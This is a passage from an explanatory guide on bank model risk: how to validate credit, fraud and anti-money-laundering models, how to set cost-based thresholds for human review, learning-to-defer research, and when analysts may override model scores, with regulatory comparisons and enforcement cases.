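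The model risk committee approves the correction. It could approve an overlay, a manual adjustment to the model's output such as multiplying it by 1.5, while the developers work on a permanent correction. Even if the adjustment is accurate, the head of lending should agree to it too, because it moves people across both thresholds and so affects lending policy. If scores in the top band are evenly spread, about 1,670 of last year's 10,000 borrowers would have gone to an analyst instead of getting automatic approval. At 60 files a day, that is 28 days' work for one analyst. Applicants with an old score between 10% and 15% would move from the review band to automatic refusal.

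Outcomes analysis is weaker where the bank cannot see the outcome, as with applicants it refused. In the review band, it sees outcomes only for the loans its analysts approved. Those loans may have performed better than their scores implied because the analysts chose well. A model adjusted to fit them could underestimate the risk of the other applicants in the band.

Money-laundering models are harder still to check, because the bank may never learn whether a suspicion was correct. Banks can count how many alerts their staff considered suspicious, but this measures whether the model agrees with the staff, and it leaves out the customers the model missed. To estimate how many it missed, analysts can investigate a random sample of customers who raised no alert. If they find 2 suspicious customers among 500, the best estimate for 200,000 unflagged customers is 800, but with such a small sample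 the 95% confidence interval runs from about 100 to 2,900.

Sometimes the right correction is to retire the model. OSFI's reasons for doing so include a severe failure, repeated breaches of performance limits and excessive overrides. Analysts' overrides can therefore have some influence on whether the model stays in use. If analysts keep overturning refusals for people returning from parental leave, the owner should treat the pattern as evidence about both the model and the analysts. OSFI also advises firms to keep a retired model for a time as a benchmark or fallback, and to watch for effects on other systems. For instance, a pricing model that uses the old risk score will need a new input to replace it.

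### How far the American guidance reaches

The agencies say that SR 26-2 sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with it. Davis Polk, a law firm, calls this a deliberate departure from the 2011 guidance, which examiners had long treated as if it were law. The agencies can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to "unsafe or unsound practices". An examiner could object if a bank skipped the validation described in the guidance and was lending recklessly as a result, but not to the skipped validation alone.

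This approach has advantages. Davis Polk notes that many people considered the 2011 guidance too prescriptive and unclear in important places. A bank that validates every model to the same standard may spend less time on the few that could ruin it. But examiners may find it harder to press for better checks before a weak model has done damage, when checks are most useful.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also matter to a smaller bank that uses many complex models or does business outside traditional community banking. A small bank that approves most of its loans with a machine-learning model could therefore have good reason to follow it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, also withdrew the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models.

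The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This includes conventional machine learning but not simple arithmetic or fixed rules that don't use such theories. The agencies also exclude generative AI and AI agents because these are "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank decides what controls the excluded systems need.

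These exclusions cover a growing part of the pipeline. The large bank described earlier has an AI agent that helps write card fraud rules. The guidance doesn't cover the agent, and probably doesn't cover any simple fixed rules it writes, but it does cover the model that scores the payments. A fraud could get through because of any of the three.

In April the agencies said they planned to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, "in the near future". It would cover model risk in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative AI and agents. The OCC's *2026 bulletins* (2026), which runs to 2 December, does not list the request. It includes the OCC's November framework for examiners and September's proposed guidance on third-party risk. The proposed guidance could affect how banks check the models they buy, and the agencies extended its comment period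 in November.

### Where Britain and Canada ask for more

The British guidance is *SS1/23* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. It covers every type of model that informs a business decision, whatever the technology and whether the bank built or bought it. Independent validation is one of its five principles. The PRA also expects firms to make a suitable senior manager responsible for the whole framework for managing model risk.

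However, SS1/23 applies only to banks, building societies and certain investment firms that have permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It does not cover a British lender without that permission, even if a machine-learning model makes most of the lender's loan decisions. The PRA had updated the statement by August 2026, so firms should check the 2023 version against the current one.

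Canada's E-23 has a wider scope. From 1 May 2027 it will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers, in proportion to their size and risk. Firms asked for a narrower definition of a model, but OSFI kept it broad on purpose. The definition includes AI methods and techniques based on judgement, so it could cover a rule that an experienced investigator wrote without using statistics.

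| | United States: SR 26-2 | United Kingdom: SS1/23, 2023 version | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 17 April 2026 | 17 May 2024 | 1 May 2027 |
| Firms | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Firms with permission to use internal models for capital | All federally regulated financial institutions |
| Generative AI and agents | Excluded | No exclusion by technology | No exclusion, and AI methods expressly included |
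| Who validates | People independent enough to be objective | Independent validators | Reviewers independent of development |

On validation, the American agencies and OSFI differ in emphasis. The American agencies want objective validators and warn about conflicts of interest, but they say that the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff. That makes sense for a bank where only four people understand the model, but it could also encourage two developers to validate each other's work, each hoping for an easy review in return. OSFI says plainly that review should be independent of development, though it lets firms use outside reviewers.

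OSFI is also more specific about what should happen after launch. Firms should review a model again if it breaches performance limits, its data changes significantly or it is modified. They should have contingency plans in case a model fails or becomes unavailable. For each model that carries more than negligible risk, they should record the reviewer, the approver, the approved uses, the known limitations and the next review date. If the marketing team was using the loan score without approval, an auditor could quickly see that from the record.

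Another advantage of the Canadian risk rating is that it can reflect the model's autonomy and its effects on customers, while the American agencies define model risk in terms of adverse financial consequences. A model that wrongly flags honest cafés may seriously harm those customers while losing the bank very little money. OSFI also bases the rating on inherent risk, the risk before controls, which avoids the circularity in the OCC's risk tiers.

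### Rule-based systems need completeness checks

A system that makes no predictions can still fail badly. In sanctions screening, a bank checks its customers against an official list of people and organisations under financial restrictions. A screening system that only follows fixed matching rules falls outside the American definition of a model.

In 2024 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Starling Bank almost £29 million for failings in its financial crime controls. Since 2017 the bank's automated system had screened customers against only a fraction of the names on the sanctions list, and Starling did not discover this until January 2023. The fine also covered accounts that Starling had opened for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

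A validator who examined only Starling's alerts could have missed the fault, because names missing from the system raise no alerts. The fault could have existed even if the matching rules worked perfectly on every name in the system. Validators therefore need to check for completeness, meaning that everything that should enter the system does.

The simplest completeness check is to compare the official list with the names in the screening system after every update. Testers can also enter names from the official list as if they were new customers and see whether each raises an alert. If a share *m* of the list is missing, the chance that *k* randomly chosen names will reveal the gap is approximately

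1 − (1 − *m*)^*k*.

If 90% of the names are missing from the system, two test names will reveal the problem 99% of the time. If only 1% are missing, ten test names will reveal it less than 10% of the time, and testers need about 300 for a 95% chance of finding it. Software can compare the full lists with much less work. Test names are still useful for detecting when a name is in the system but fails to raise an alert.

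Banks also need to check that every customer reaches the screening system, since even a complete sanctions list can't catch customers who are never compared with it. Payments need the same check. The fraud model in the earlier example raises 2,088 alerts from 100,000 payments a day. If a software change stops 40% of payments from reaching it, alerts will fall to about 1,250. The fraud team may welcome the lighter workload and miss the fault unless someone also counts the payments going in.

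## Setting thresholds and choosing which cases people see

Once a bank trusts its fraud model's scores, it has to choose the two review-band thresholds that divide the work between the model and the analysts. A statistician can calculate the best thresholds from a few costs, but management has to supply those costs, and some are judgements about how the bank should treat its customers.

### When a review is worth its cost

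Suppose a payment has probability *p* of being fraudulent. A review costs *c*, a missed fraud loses *M*, and blocking an honest payment costs *B*. An analyst detects a fraud with probability *s* and wrongly blocks an honest payment with probability *f*. The bank has three choices:

| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Release | *pM* |
| Block | (1 − *p*)*B* |
| Review | *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *p*)*fB* |

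The cost of a review has three parts: the analyst's time, the frauds the analyst misses and the honest payments the analyst blocks. Review is cheaper than release when this total is less than *pM*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *c* + *fB* < *p*(*sM* + *fB*), so review beats release when

*p* > (*c* + *fB*) / (*sM* + *fB*).

The upper limit comes from comparing review with blocking. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*B* is less than the cost of review, which rearranges to

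*p* > ((1 − *f*)*B* − *c*) / ((1 − *s*)*M* + (1 − *f*)*B*).

In this example, a review costs a bank £8, a missed fraud £500 and a wrong block £50, and analysts catch 85% of the frauds they review and wrongly block 5% of the honest payments. Review becomes cheaper than release when the probability of fraud exceeds 10.5/427.5, or about 2.5%, and blocking becomes cheaper than review above 39.5/122.5, or about 32%. The bank should release payments below 2.5%, block those above 32% and review the rest.

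Now suppose 6,000 payments fall in that band and 480 of them are frauds.

| Choice for the whole band | Reviews | Missed frauds | Honest payments blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release all | £0 | £240,000 | £0 | £240,000 |
| Block all | £0 | £0 | £276,000 | £276,000 |
| Review all | £48,000 | £36,000 | £13,800 | £97,800 |

Review saves £142,200 compared with release, the cheaper of the two automatic choices. But if the analysts caught fewer than about 26% of the frauds, the bank would do better to release the whole band and save their salaries.

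The 26% is an average for the band, and the required catch rate is much higher near the bottom. For a payment with a 3% chance of fraud, review pays for itself only if analysts catch about 70% of such frauds. A bank that finds its analysts catch fewer frauds than it thought should therefore narrow the band before considering whether to abolish review.

### The costs behind the thresholds

Changing one cost at a time shows how much the thresholds depend on management's assumptions.

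| Assumption | Review from | Block from |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2.5% | 32% |
| A wrong block costs £200, not £50 | 4.1% | 69% |
| Analysts catch 50% of frauds, not 85% | 4.2% | 13% |
| A review costs £20, not £8 | 5.3% | 22% |
| A missed fraud loses £5,000, not £500 | 0.25% | 5% |

The bank can work out *c* from its payroll and *M* from its fraud losses. *B* is harder to estimate because it includes the customer's embarrassment, the call to the bank and the chance that the customer switches to another card, most of which the bank doesn't record. Yet a bank that sets *B* at £50 will automatically block a payment with a 50% chance of fraud, while one that sets it at £200 will send the same payment to an analyst. The head of payments, rather than a developer tuning the model, should choose this figure and record the reasons, because choosing it means setting customer policy.

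The last row is a reason to vary the thresholds with payment size. If all payments share a single pair of thresholds, reviewers will spend too much time on small purchases and too little on large transfers.

The rule also assumes that *p* is accurate, so if the model underestimates risk, as in the earlier loan example, both thresholds will be too high.

The same algebra works for loans, where *M* is the loss on a default and *B* is the profit from a good borrower. It fits money laundering badly because most of the harm from a missed case falls on people outside the bank, and because the bank is legally required to report suspicions whether or not an investigation pays for itself.

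### What changes when there are too few analysts

The rule assumes that an analyst is always free. If the bank can review only 4,000 of the 6,000 payments, taking the highest scores first and releasing the rest wastes reviews. Blocking a payment at 30% costs only slightly more than reviewing it, so a review saves less than £3. Reviewing a payment at 3% also saves less than £3, compared with releasing it. The saving is greatest, at about £28, at a score of *B*/(*M* + *B*), or 9.1%, where release and blocking cost the same.

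A bank short of analysts should therefore narrow the band from both ends, which has the same effect as raising *c*. If a review costs £20, the band runs from 5.3% to 22%, and at about £36 its two ends meet. A bank with no analysts would use a single threshold of 9.1%, releasing payments below it and blocking those above.

Time limits make a shortage of analysts worse. On Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, a bank can't reverse a payment once it has settled. It can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or 60 at night, after which the payment goes through if nobody has reviewed it. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) compares two rules in a simulation of this system calibrated to the Brazilian central bank's data. The fixed rule automatically blocks the payments with the highest scores and sends the next highest to analysts. The queue-aware rule blocks nothing automatically,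 but raises its alert threshold as the queue grows.

| Team and rule | Alerts that expired unreviewed | Victims' money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Six analysts, fixed rule | 2% | 12% |
| Six analysts, queue-aware rule | 1% | 22% |
| Three analysts, fixed rule | 77% | 32% |
| Three analysts, queue-aware rule | 12% | 31% |

With no intervention, victims lost 79% of the money. The fixed rule did clearly better than that with a full team, but halving the team removed its advantage. Its losses would have been even higher if the simulation didn't assume that every bank on the network follows the same rule, which gives later banks a chance to stop stolen money as the thieves move it on. For a bank acting alone, the relevant figure is the share caught before the first payment settles. With three analysts, that was 24% under the fixed rule and 40% under the queue-aware rule.

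The 77% is surprisingly high. The alerts were enough work for about five analysts, so three should have managed roughly 60% of them. The three probably did worse because they took alerts in order of arrival, so they often opened one with too little time left to finish it. If so, a bank in this position would gain from dropping alerts that are about to expire.

According to the cost calculation, a rule should block automatically and also adjust to the queue, but neither rule does both. Changing the rota was a cheaper improvement. When Zeimarani and colleagues matched analysts' shifts to the times when payments arrive, instead of spreading the same total hours evenly over the day, the share of the fixed rule's alerts that expired fell from 52% to 2%. These results depend on review times and detection rates that they assumed because they found no public source.

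### Learning to defer

The idea of a band in which the machine makes no decision goes back to C. K. Chow's work in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's rule for two classes, which is to decide automatically when *p* is below *c* or above 1 − *c*, and otherwise to "reject" the case, meaning pass it on rather than refuse the customer. Chow's rule is the one derived above with *M* and *B* both equal to 1 and a reviewer who never makes a mistake. A survey, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), gives the basic condition that passing a case on must cost less than getting it wrong. With two classes it must cost less than half as much, because otherwise *c* is at least 1 − *c* and the band disappears.

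The card payment example at the start used thresholds of 20% and 80%, which are the ones Chow's rule gives when *c* is 0.2. A bank using those thresholds is treating a missed fraud and a wrong refusal as equally bad, and a check as a fifth as bad as either, perhaps without meaning to.

Chow's rule accounts for how unsure the model is, but not for whether a person would do better. "Learning to defer" methods estimate both. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) trained a model that can either predict or hand the case to an expert, using a single objective that covers the errors of both. They proved that the objective is consistent, meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the best division of cases between the model and the expert.

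The cost rule shows the benefit. Zeimarani and colleagues assume that analysts stop 85% of account takeovers, where an unfamiliar device can reveal the fraud, but only 55% of scams in which the victim authorises the payment. If a payment has a 20% chance of fraud and the other costs are as before, reviewing a suspected takeover costs £25 and blocking it costs £40, so it should go to an analyst. Reviewing a suspected scam costs £55, while blocking it still costs £40, so the bank should block it. The decisions differ despite the identical scores because analysts are less likely to stop the scam.

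#### Tests on fraud review

A bank with several analysts can also choose which of them sees each case. Testing this properly requires many analysts' decisions on the same cases, and no bank has published such data for fraud. *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) therefore simulates 50 fraud analysts, using a public dataset of a million synthetic bank account applications. Each analyst makes errors that depend on the details of the application, and some are biased against older customers or heavily swayed by the model's score.

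The simplest method tested declined the 5% of applications with the highest scores, assigned the next highest to analysts at random until they were at capacity, and accepted the rest. Two more complex methods predicted each analyst's errors and assigned cases accordingly. The loss counted each missed fraud as 1 and each wrong refusal as about 0.05. The model alone had a loss of 918. With a mixed team, the loss was between 746 and 768 for the simplest method and between 765 and 790 for the more complex ones. Most of the gain came from adding analysts, and using their predicted errors to assign cases made the results slightly worse.

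Alves and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to predict individual errors well. One of the more sophisticated methods did perform best when every analyst on the team had simple habits, such as following the model's score.

A second method, DeCCaF, did better. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) gave it about 2,900 past decisions from each of nine synthetic analysts. Each past case had a decision from only one analyst, as would be normal in a bank. DeCCaF estimates how likely each analyst and the model are to be right about each new alert. It then assigns a whole batch at once, within each analyst's workload limit, so that it doesn't use the best analyst's capacity on easy cases.

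Across six scenarios, DeCCaF reduced weighted errors by 8.4% on average. In one scenario, where a missed fraud counted as 1, weighted errors per 100 alerts were 4.58 with the model alone, 4.00 with random assignment, 3.63 with a rival method and 3.40 with DeCCaF. In another, DeCCaF did no better than random assignment. The gains are modest and come from simulated analysts whose habits never change, so a bank would need to run a trial with its own staff before relying on these results.

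The DeCCaF study also identifies two practical problems. A model trained to specialise in the cases it will keep will do badly on the others, which matters on a day when half the analysts are ill. Alves and colleagues therefore train the model separately, on every case. The second problem is that sending the hardest cases to the best analyst will make that analyst's record look worse. Giving everyone some random cases allows a fair comparison and provides fresh data on how each person decides.

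Later methods no longer assume that people are equally reliable all day. The method in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) tracks how many cases a person has already handled. One of the paper's simulated experts starts at 90% accuracy, rises to 100%, then declines towards 70% as the session goes on. The method beat earlier ones at the same human workload, though on image classification rather than fraud. In the cost rule, fatigue lowers *s*, so the review band should be narrower at the end of a shift than in the middle.

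*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) accounts for the cost of both reviewing cases and keeping them waiting. Its system has to learn when to defer while it operates, using reviews that arrive late and cover only the cases it sent for review.

### Sampling below the threshold

That last difficulty affects every review band. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes it on social media platforms, where human moderators review only the posts that an algorithm selects, so the algorithm learns from a biased sample. In a bank, if the model gives a new kind of fraud low scores, no analyst sees it, so nobody labels the examples that would teach the model to recognise it.

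Below-threshold sampling is the usual remedy. The bank sends analysts some cases that it would otherwise have released, chosen at random from just under the threshold, to test whether the threshold is in the right place. (A random sample of all unflagged customers, like the one in the money-laundering example earlier, instead estimates how many cases the system misses in total.)

Suppose the bank samples 1,000 payments scored between 1.5% and 2.5%, and the model predicts about 20 frauds. If the model is right, analysts who catch 85% of frauds should find 17, but they would also wrongly reject about 49 honest payments. Counting all 66 as frauds would make fraud look more than three times as common as it is. The bank should therefore check with the cardholder before counting a rejected payment as fraud. If cardholders confirm 40 frauds, the true number is probably about 47, or 4.7% of the sample,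 because analysts miss 15% of frauds. That is well above the 2.5% at which review becomes worthwhile, so these payments should be going to analysts.

*FAA Framework* (2025), which tested an AI system for investigating card fraud, found that many missed frauds had scores close to the threshold. Having the system investigate borderline transactions raised the share of frauds caught from 68.0% to 74.3% on one dataset and from 68.7% to 79.0% on another, although it worked on a balanced sample of only 500 transactions.

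A bank can also make the model's authority depend on the samples. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes letting a model approve payments on its own only while random audits indicate that fraud among those payments is within a limit the risk owners set beforehand, such as 2%. In one example from online shopping data, 6,643 audits had found 85 frauds, or 1.3%. The upper estimate, which allows for chance, was 1.9%, just inside the limit. The model could therefore approve 2,777 of that day's 3,267 payments. Analysts reviewed the other 490 and audited 308 of those the model had approved.

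Audits use the same analysts that automation is meant to free, so it is possible to do too many or too few. In the same data, with results arriving three days late, the total share of payments needing a person was:

| Share of payments audited | Share needing a person, including audits |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

At a 5% audit rate, the evidence builds up too slowly to justify much automation. Above 10%, the audits take more time than they save. The best rate differed in the other datasets Deng tried, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

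Deng also proves that past audits cannot guarantee today's risk unless someone assumes a limit on how fast fraud is changing. When Deng allowed for the fraud rate rising by 0.05 percentage points a day, the share of shopping payments the model could handle alone fell from 84% to 5%. This limit can't be determined from the data, so the risk function should choose it. The experiments simulated audits using the datasets' own labels, so the simulated audits were more accurate than real ones would be.

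### Raising the threshold to clear a backlog

A manager with too many alerts can shorten the queue by raising the threshold. Suppose 2,400 of the 6,000 payments in the review band score below 5%, and 84 of them are frauds. Raising the lower threshold from 2.5% to 5% cuts the number of reviews by 40% and saves £19,200. The share of reviewed payments that are frauds rises from 8% to 11%, so the model appears to have improved. But fraud losses increase by £35,700. Even with another £5,790 saved by wrongly blocking fewer payments, the bank is £10,710 worse off.

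Those losses will at least show up when cardholders complain. Money laundering may prompt no complaint, so the manager sees a shorter queue and more accurate alerts but no evidence of the missed cases.

From at least 2009 until 2014, U.S. Bank limited how many alerts its monitoring system produced, according to the *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The limits allowed the bank to employ fewer investigators. In 2012 it had about 30, with assets of more than $340 billion. An employee's notes described the number of alerts worked as "based solely on staffing levels".

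The bank also did below-threshold testing, which showed that its thresholds were too high. In November 2011 its staff concluded that, over the previous year, an average of half the transactions they had sampled from just below the thresholds led to a report of suspicious activity. If a threshold is in the right place, cases just below it should be barely worth investigating. Some employees wanted to lower the thresholds, but the bank instead stopped the testing in April 2012.

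A later review, mostly of six-month periods in 2013 and 2014, found that the bank had failed to report more than $318 million of suspicious activity because alerts were suppressed. The bank then filed 1,528 late reports. FinCEN announced a $185 million penalty for this and other failings, and later penalised a former executive, Michael LaFontaine. FinCEN said subordinates and regulators had warned him that capping alerts was dangerous.

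Letting the queue of alerts grow can delay reports of suspicious activity. At Block, the company behind the payment service Cash App, the backlog rose from 18,000 alerts in 2018 to over 169,000 by 2020, according to a New York regulator's order quoted by BankersOnline. Block had failed to predict how many alerts its new customers and monitoring tools would generate, and it sometimes filed reports more than a year after the alert. CryptoSlate's *Block Inc faces $40 million fine for lax Bitcoin transactions oversight* adds that Block's system raised an alert about a Bitcoin transfer only if the receiving wallet had more than 1% exposure to wallets connected with terrorism. A large wallet could receive a great deal of terrorist money and stay below that threshold.

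A bank can sometimes raise a threshold safely, but it should first have analysts investigate a sample of the alerts it plans to drop, and go ahead only if almost none of them matter. The manager responsible for the queue shouldn't make the decision alone, and whoever approves the change should see the sample's results next to the staffing figures. If the analysts find real cases in the sample, the bank needs more investigators or a better model, and should keep the old threshold until it has one or the other.

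## How analysts assess a flagged case and override a score

Thresholds determine which cases reach an analyst. The analyst then has to find information missing from the model's data and judge whether it matters. Most of the evidence on how well people do this comes from lending, because lenders eventually see who repaid.

### One application, step by step

Suppose a self-employed plasterer asks the bank from the earlier examples for £8,000 to replace her van. The model gives her a 17% chance of default, above the 15% refusal threshold, and she appeals. The analyst sees the application, the score and the three inputs that raised it most: two missed card payments in May, a fall in income and a new loan in June.

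The analyst first checks that the data are right. If the missed payments belong to someone with a similar name, the analyst should correct the record and score the application again. Counting this correction as an override would distort the bank's figures on how well its analysts judge cases.

The analyst next works out what evidence the model lacked. The score already reflects the missed payments, so the analyst shouldn't count them again as a reason to refuse. But the model had no data on why the plasterer missed them. She says she broke her wrist at the end of April and could not work for two months.

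Her account is plausible, but so are others. The analyst asks for bank statements and compares what each explanation predicts with what they show.

| Explanation | What the statements should show | What they show |
|---|---|---|
| An injury stopped her working | Income falls in May and recovers when she returns | £3,400 a month until April, £600 in May and June, £3,300 since |
| She is losing customers | Income was already falling before May, or stays low | Steady income before May, and the same builders paying her now |
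| She is borrowing to repay older debts | The June loan goes to other lenders | The £2,000 loan went on rent and food |

A hospital letter would confirm the injury but could not rule out the other two explanations. The statements are better evidence because they could have contradicted her. They also confirm the new debt, which she has to repay along with anything the bank lends. The analyst therefore approves £5,000, enough for an older van.

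The analyst records the score, the model version, each new fact and its source, the explanations ruled out, and the decision. A colleague can check a note like "Income stopped for two months after an injury and has been normal since July, per statements", but not one like "strong applicant". The bank may also need the note when it gives an applicant reasons for its decision.

An analyst should escalate a case that exceeds their authority, involves someone they know or contains documents that look forged. They should also escalate if the evidence still fits two explanations that would lead to different decisions.

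The same method works for the café with the sudden rise in cash deposits. A second branch could explain the cash, but it should also bring extra rent, wages and card takings. If only the cash has risen, the analyst needs another explanation.

### Whether to show the score first

The analyst in this example saw the score at the start. This saves time, and the list of inputs shows where to look. But it also increases the risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The alternative is to hide the score until the analyst has written down a provisional decision.

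An analyst's independent view is useful if the analyst and the model make different mistakes. Suppose the model misses 10% of bad loans and an analyst working alone misses 20%. If their errors are unrelated, only 2% of bad loans will be missed by both, and the bank can investigate the cases on which they disagree. If the analyst copies the model's score, the bank still misses 10%. In practice, their errors overlap more than in this example, since a convincing forged payslip can lead both to miss the same bad loan.

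Hiding the score doesn't make the analyst fully independent. If the queue contains only flagged cases, the analyst knows that every applicant scored badly. To avoid this, the bank would have to mix in some applications that the model would have approved.

Experiments support asking analysts to question the model, but they don't settle when to reveal the score. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on loan evaluation. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate the AI's recommendations critically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Lu and Zhang's *1 + 1 > 2?* reports another field experiment, at an Asian microloan company. Evaluators there made better approval decisions, with less gender bias, when they had both a large amount of information and machine-generated explanations. An analyst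 who starts without the score should therefore still see the model's reasons before making a final decision.

A bank could hide the score in one case in ten until the analyst has recorded a first view. It would then learn how often the score changes analysts' minds, and eventually whether their first or final view was better, without slowing down every review.

### What people can add, and what they should leave out

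A Chinese small-business lender automated all its lending decisions in 2021, then brought loan officers back in mid-2023. A new cap on interest rates had limited how much more it could charge for risk, and competition was pushing it to lend to a wider range of businesses. Its model now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. A randomly chosen officer then meets online for about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee handling the application. The officer makes the final decision and records the reasons.

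In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) studied 18,490 loans that 24 of these officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. The average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan on the model's terms. This is a gain of about 9% before the cost of the officers' time, but the officers' changes reduced profit on about 43% of the loans.

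The size of the gain depends on assumptions about loans the lender never made. Chen and colleagues assumed that borrowers would have defaulted equally often on the model's terms, and that the lender would have lent the money from refused loans to others at the average rate. The officers also approved larger loans, averaging 161,846 yuan instead of 126,947, and loan size was the main source of the differences in profit. Few borrowers in the sample failed to repay their principal, partly because the lender's collection methods can include shaming them in front of relatives and business associates. The results therefore don't show whether the officers could pick out borrowers who would never repay.

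The officers' notes can show which information went with better decisions. The table converts the study's estimates into percentages of the amount lent, so 0.5 points is about £40 on an £8,000 loan.

| Feature of the case | Change in the officer's contribution to profit, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Relatives willing to support the borrower | +0.5 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | +0.4 |
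| Long written comments | +0.4 |
| Discussion of the business's prospects | +0.2 |
| Referral by an existing client or acquaintance | +0.2 |
| Borrower has loans from other institutions | −1.5 |
| Officer and borrower share a hometown | −1.0 |
| Officer is behind colleagues in loans approved | −0.7 |
| Application comes from a remote area, where officers supervise staff less | −0.6 |
| Officer asks for information the model has already processed | −0.5 |
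| Decision falls around a holiday | −0.4 |
| Decision falls in the busiest hours | −0.2 |

Useful notes often explained something the model could only record. One officer wrote that a borrower's debts had risen because of a home renovation that was now finished. By contrast, an officer's sales record or a shared hometown has little to do with whether the business can repay.

When an officer requests data the model has already processed, Chen and colleagues interpret the request as a sign that the officer distrusts algorithms. Officers may also make such requests when a case is confusing, so the request itself may not cause the worse result. Still, there is little reason to expect a person to learn more from a financial statement than the model already has.

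Some information that predicts repayment is unfair or illegal to use. The US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's *Consumer Compliance Examination Manual* (2025) explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in any aspect of a credit transaction on grounds that include race, religion, national origin, sex and marital status. An American analyst who treated family support as a strength, as the Chinese officers did, could favour married applicants. An analyst who trusts people from a familiar neighbourhood may unintentionally favour one ethnic group.

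A new fact used to override a score should bear on repayment, come with evidence and not already be part of the score. The analyst should be willing to seek it from every applicant in the same position. If the analyst phones some applicants to ask about a missed payment and refuses others without a call, the first group will have better explanations on file, and the decisions will look justified even though the others had no chance to explain.

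### An experiment with more discretion

In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) tested whether lenders did better with more freedom to adjust a machine's assessment. The 428 lenders were suppliers who let business customers pay later, and together they had nearly 500,000 borrowers. All used Credit2B, a platform where a neural network scored each borrower and recommended a credit limit.

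In November 2018 the researchers randomly gave about half the lenders a slider that could raise or lower the recommended limit, with instructions to use it for their "expertise and private information". The other lenders saw only the recommendation. Neither group knew about the experiment.

Lenders with the slider increased their departures from the recommended limits by 18% more than the control group. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, but didn't lend more overall. Over the next two months, their late payments fell by 13% more than the control group's, and their borrowers' average credit scores improved by two or three points more on a 100-point scale.

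The benefit of the extra discretion came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts, and there was no detectable difference for public companies or for private ones with accounts. This fits the idea that people help most where the model has little information. Where several suppliers were competing for the same borrower, lenders with the slider had worse payment results. Their total sales orders rose by 68% more than the control group's, so some may have accepted more credit risk to win business, whereas the model scored only the risk.

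Lenders in both groups could already depart from the recommendation to some extent, so the experiment did not compare people with a machine working alone. The average gap between the recommended limit and the amount lent was 62%. The platform didn't save the slider settings, so Costello and colleagues had to infer the slider's use from the amounts lent. Two months is also a short time to judge credit decisions. Trade credit usually carries no interest and has a much shorter term than a bank loan.

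*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in car lending in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People performed about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on risky and complex ones.

That is a problem for banks that send all their hardest cases to analysts. The two experiments are compatible if a case can be hard in different ways. A borrower with six existing loans is complicated but well documented, and a model can process the records better than a person. A small firm with no public accounts may be simple to understand once someone has spoken to the owner. The Chinese results are consistent with this, since officers did worst with borrowers who had loans elsewhere. Banks choosing cases for review should therefore consider how much relevant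 information the model lacks, as well as how close the score is to the threshold.

### Long relationships and AI scoring

A bank that has dealt with a firm for ten years may know things about it that no outsider does. In *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending*, Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi (2025) examined whether AI scoring changes how banks treat such customers. They combined quarterly data on 124 Italian banks and 170,645 firms from 2019 and 2020. Nine of the banks used AI for credit scoring at the start of the period and 14 at the end.

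Every firm in the study borrowed from at least two banks, so the researchers could compare how different banks treated the same firm in the same quarter. This helps to separate a bank's willingness to lend from the firm's need for money.

In 2019, long-standing customers of banks without AI scoring had slower loan growth and higher interest rates. The usual explanation is that a bank can charge more when rival lenders know less about the customer. Banks with AI scoring treated long-standing customers better that year, with loan growth at least 1.2% higher for a relationship of the same length. In 2020, during the pandemic, the effect of a long relationship at banks without AI scoring shifted in the borrower's favour, by 1.36% in the volume of term loans and 0.09 percentage points in interest. The effect did not change significantly at banks with AI scoring, and the two groups of banks no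 longer differed significantly.

The effect also appeared in firms' total borrowing. During the pandemic, a typical difference in relationship length was associated with 5% more term lending. Where an AI-using bank was the main lender and supplied half of the firm's credit, the increase was only 2%.

Gambacorta and colleagues did not observe individual reviews, and the banks themselves chose whether to adopt AI. The study also doesn't report whether the extra pandemic loans were repaid, so it can't show that supporting old customers was wise. But a bank that introduces AI scoring may become less willing to support long-standing customers through a bad year without anyone deciding that it should. Its lending policy should specify whether an analyst may override a score because of a long relationship, and what evidence of that relationship counts.

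### Controls on overrides

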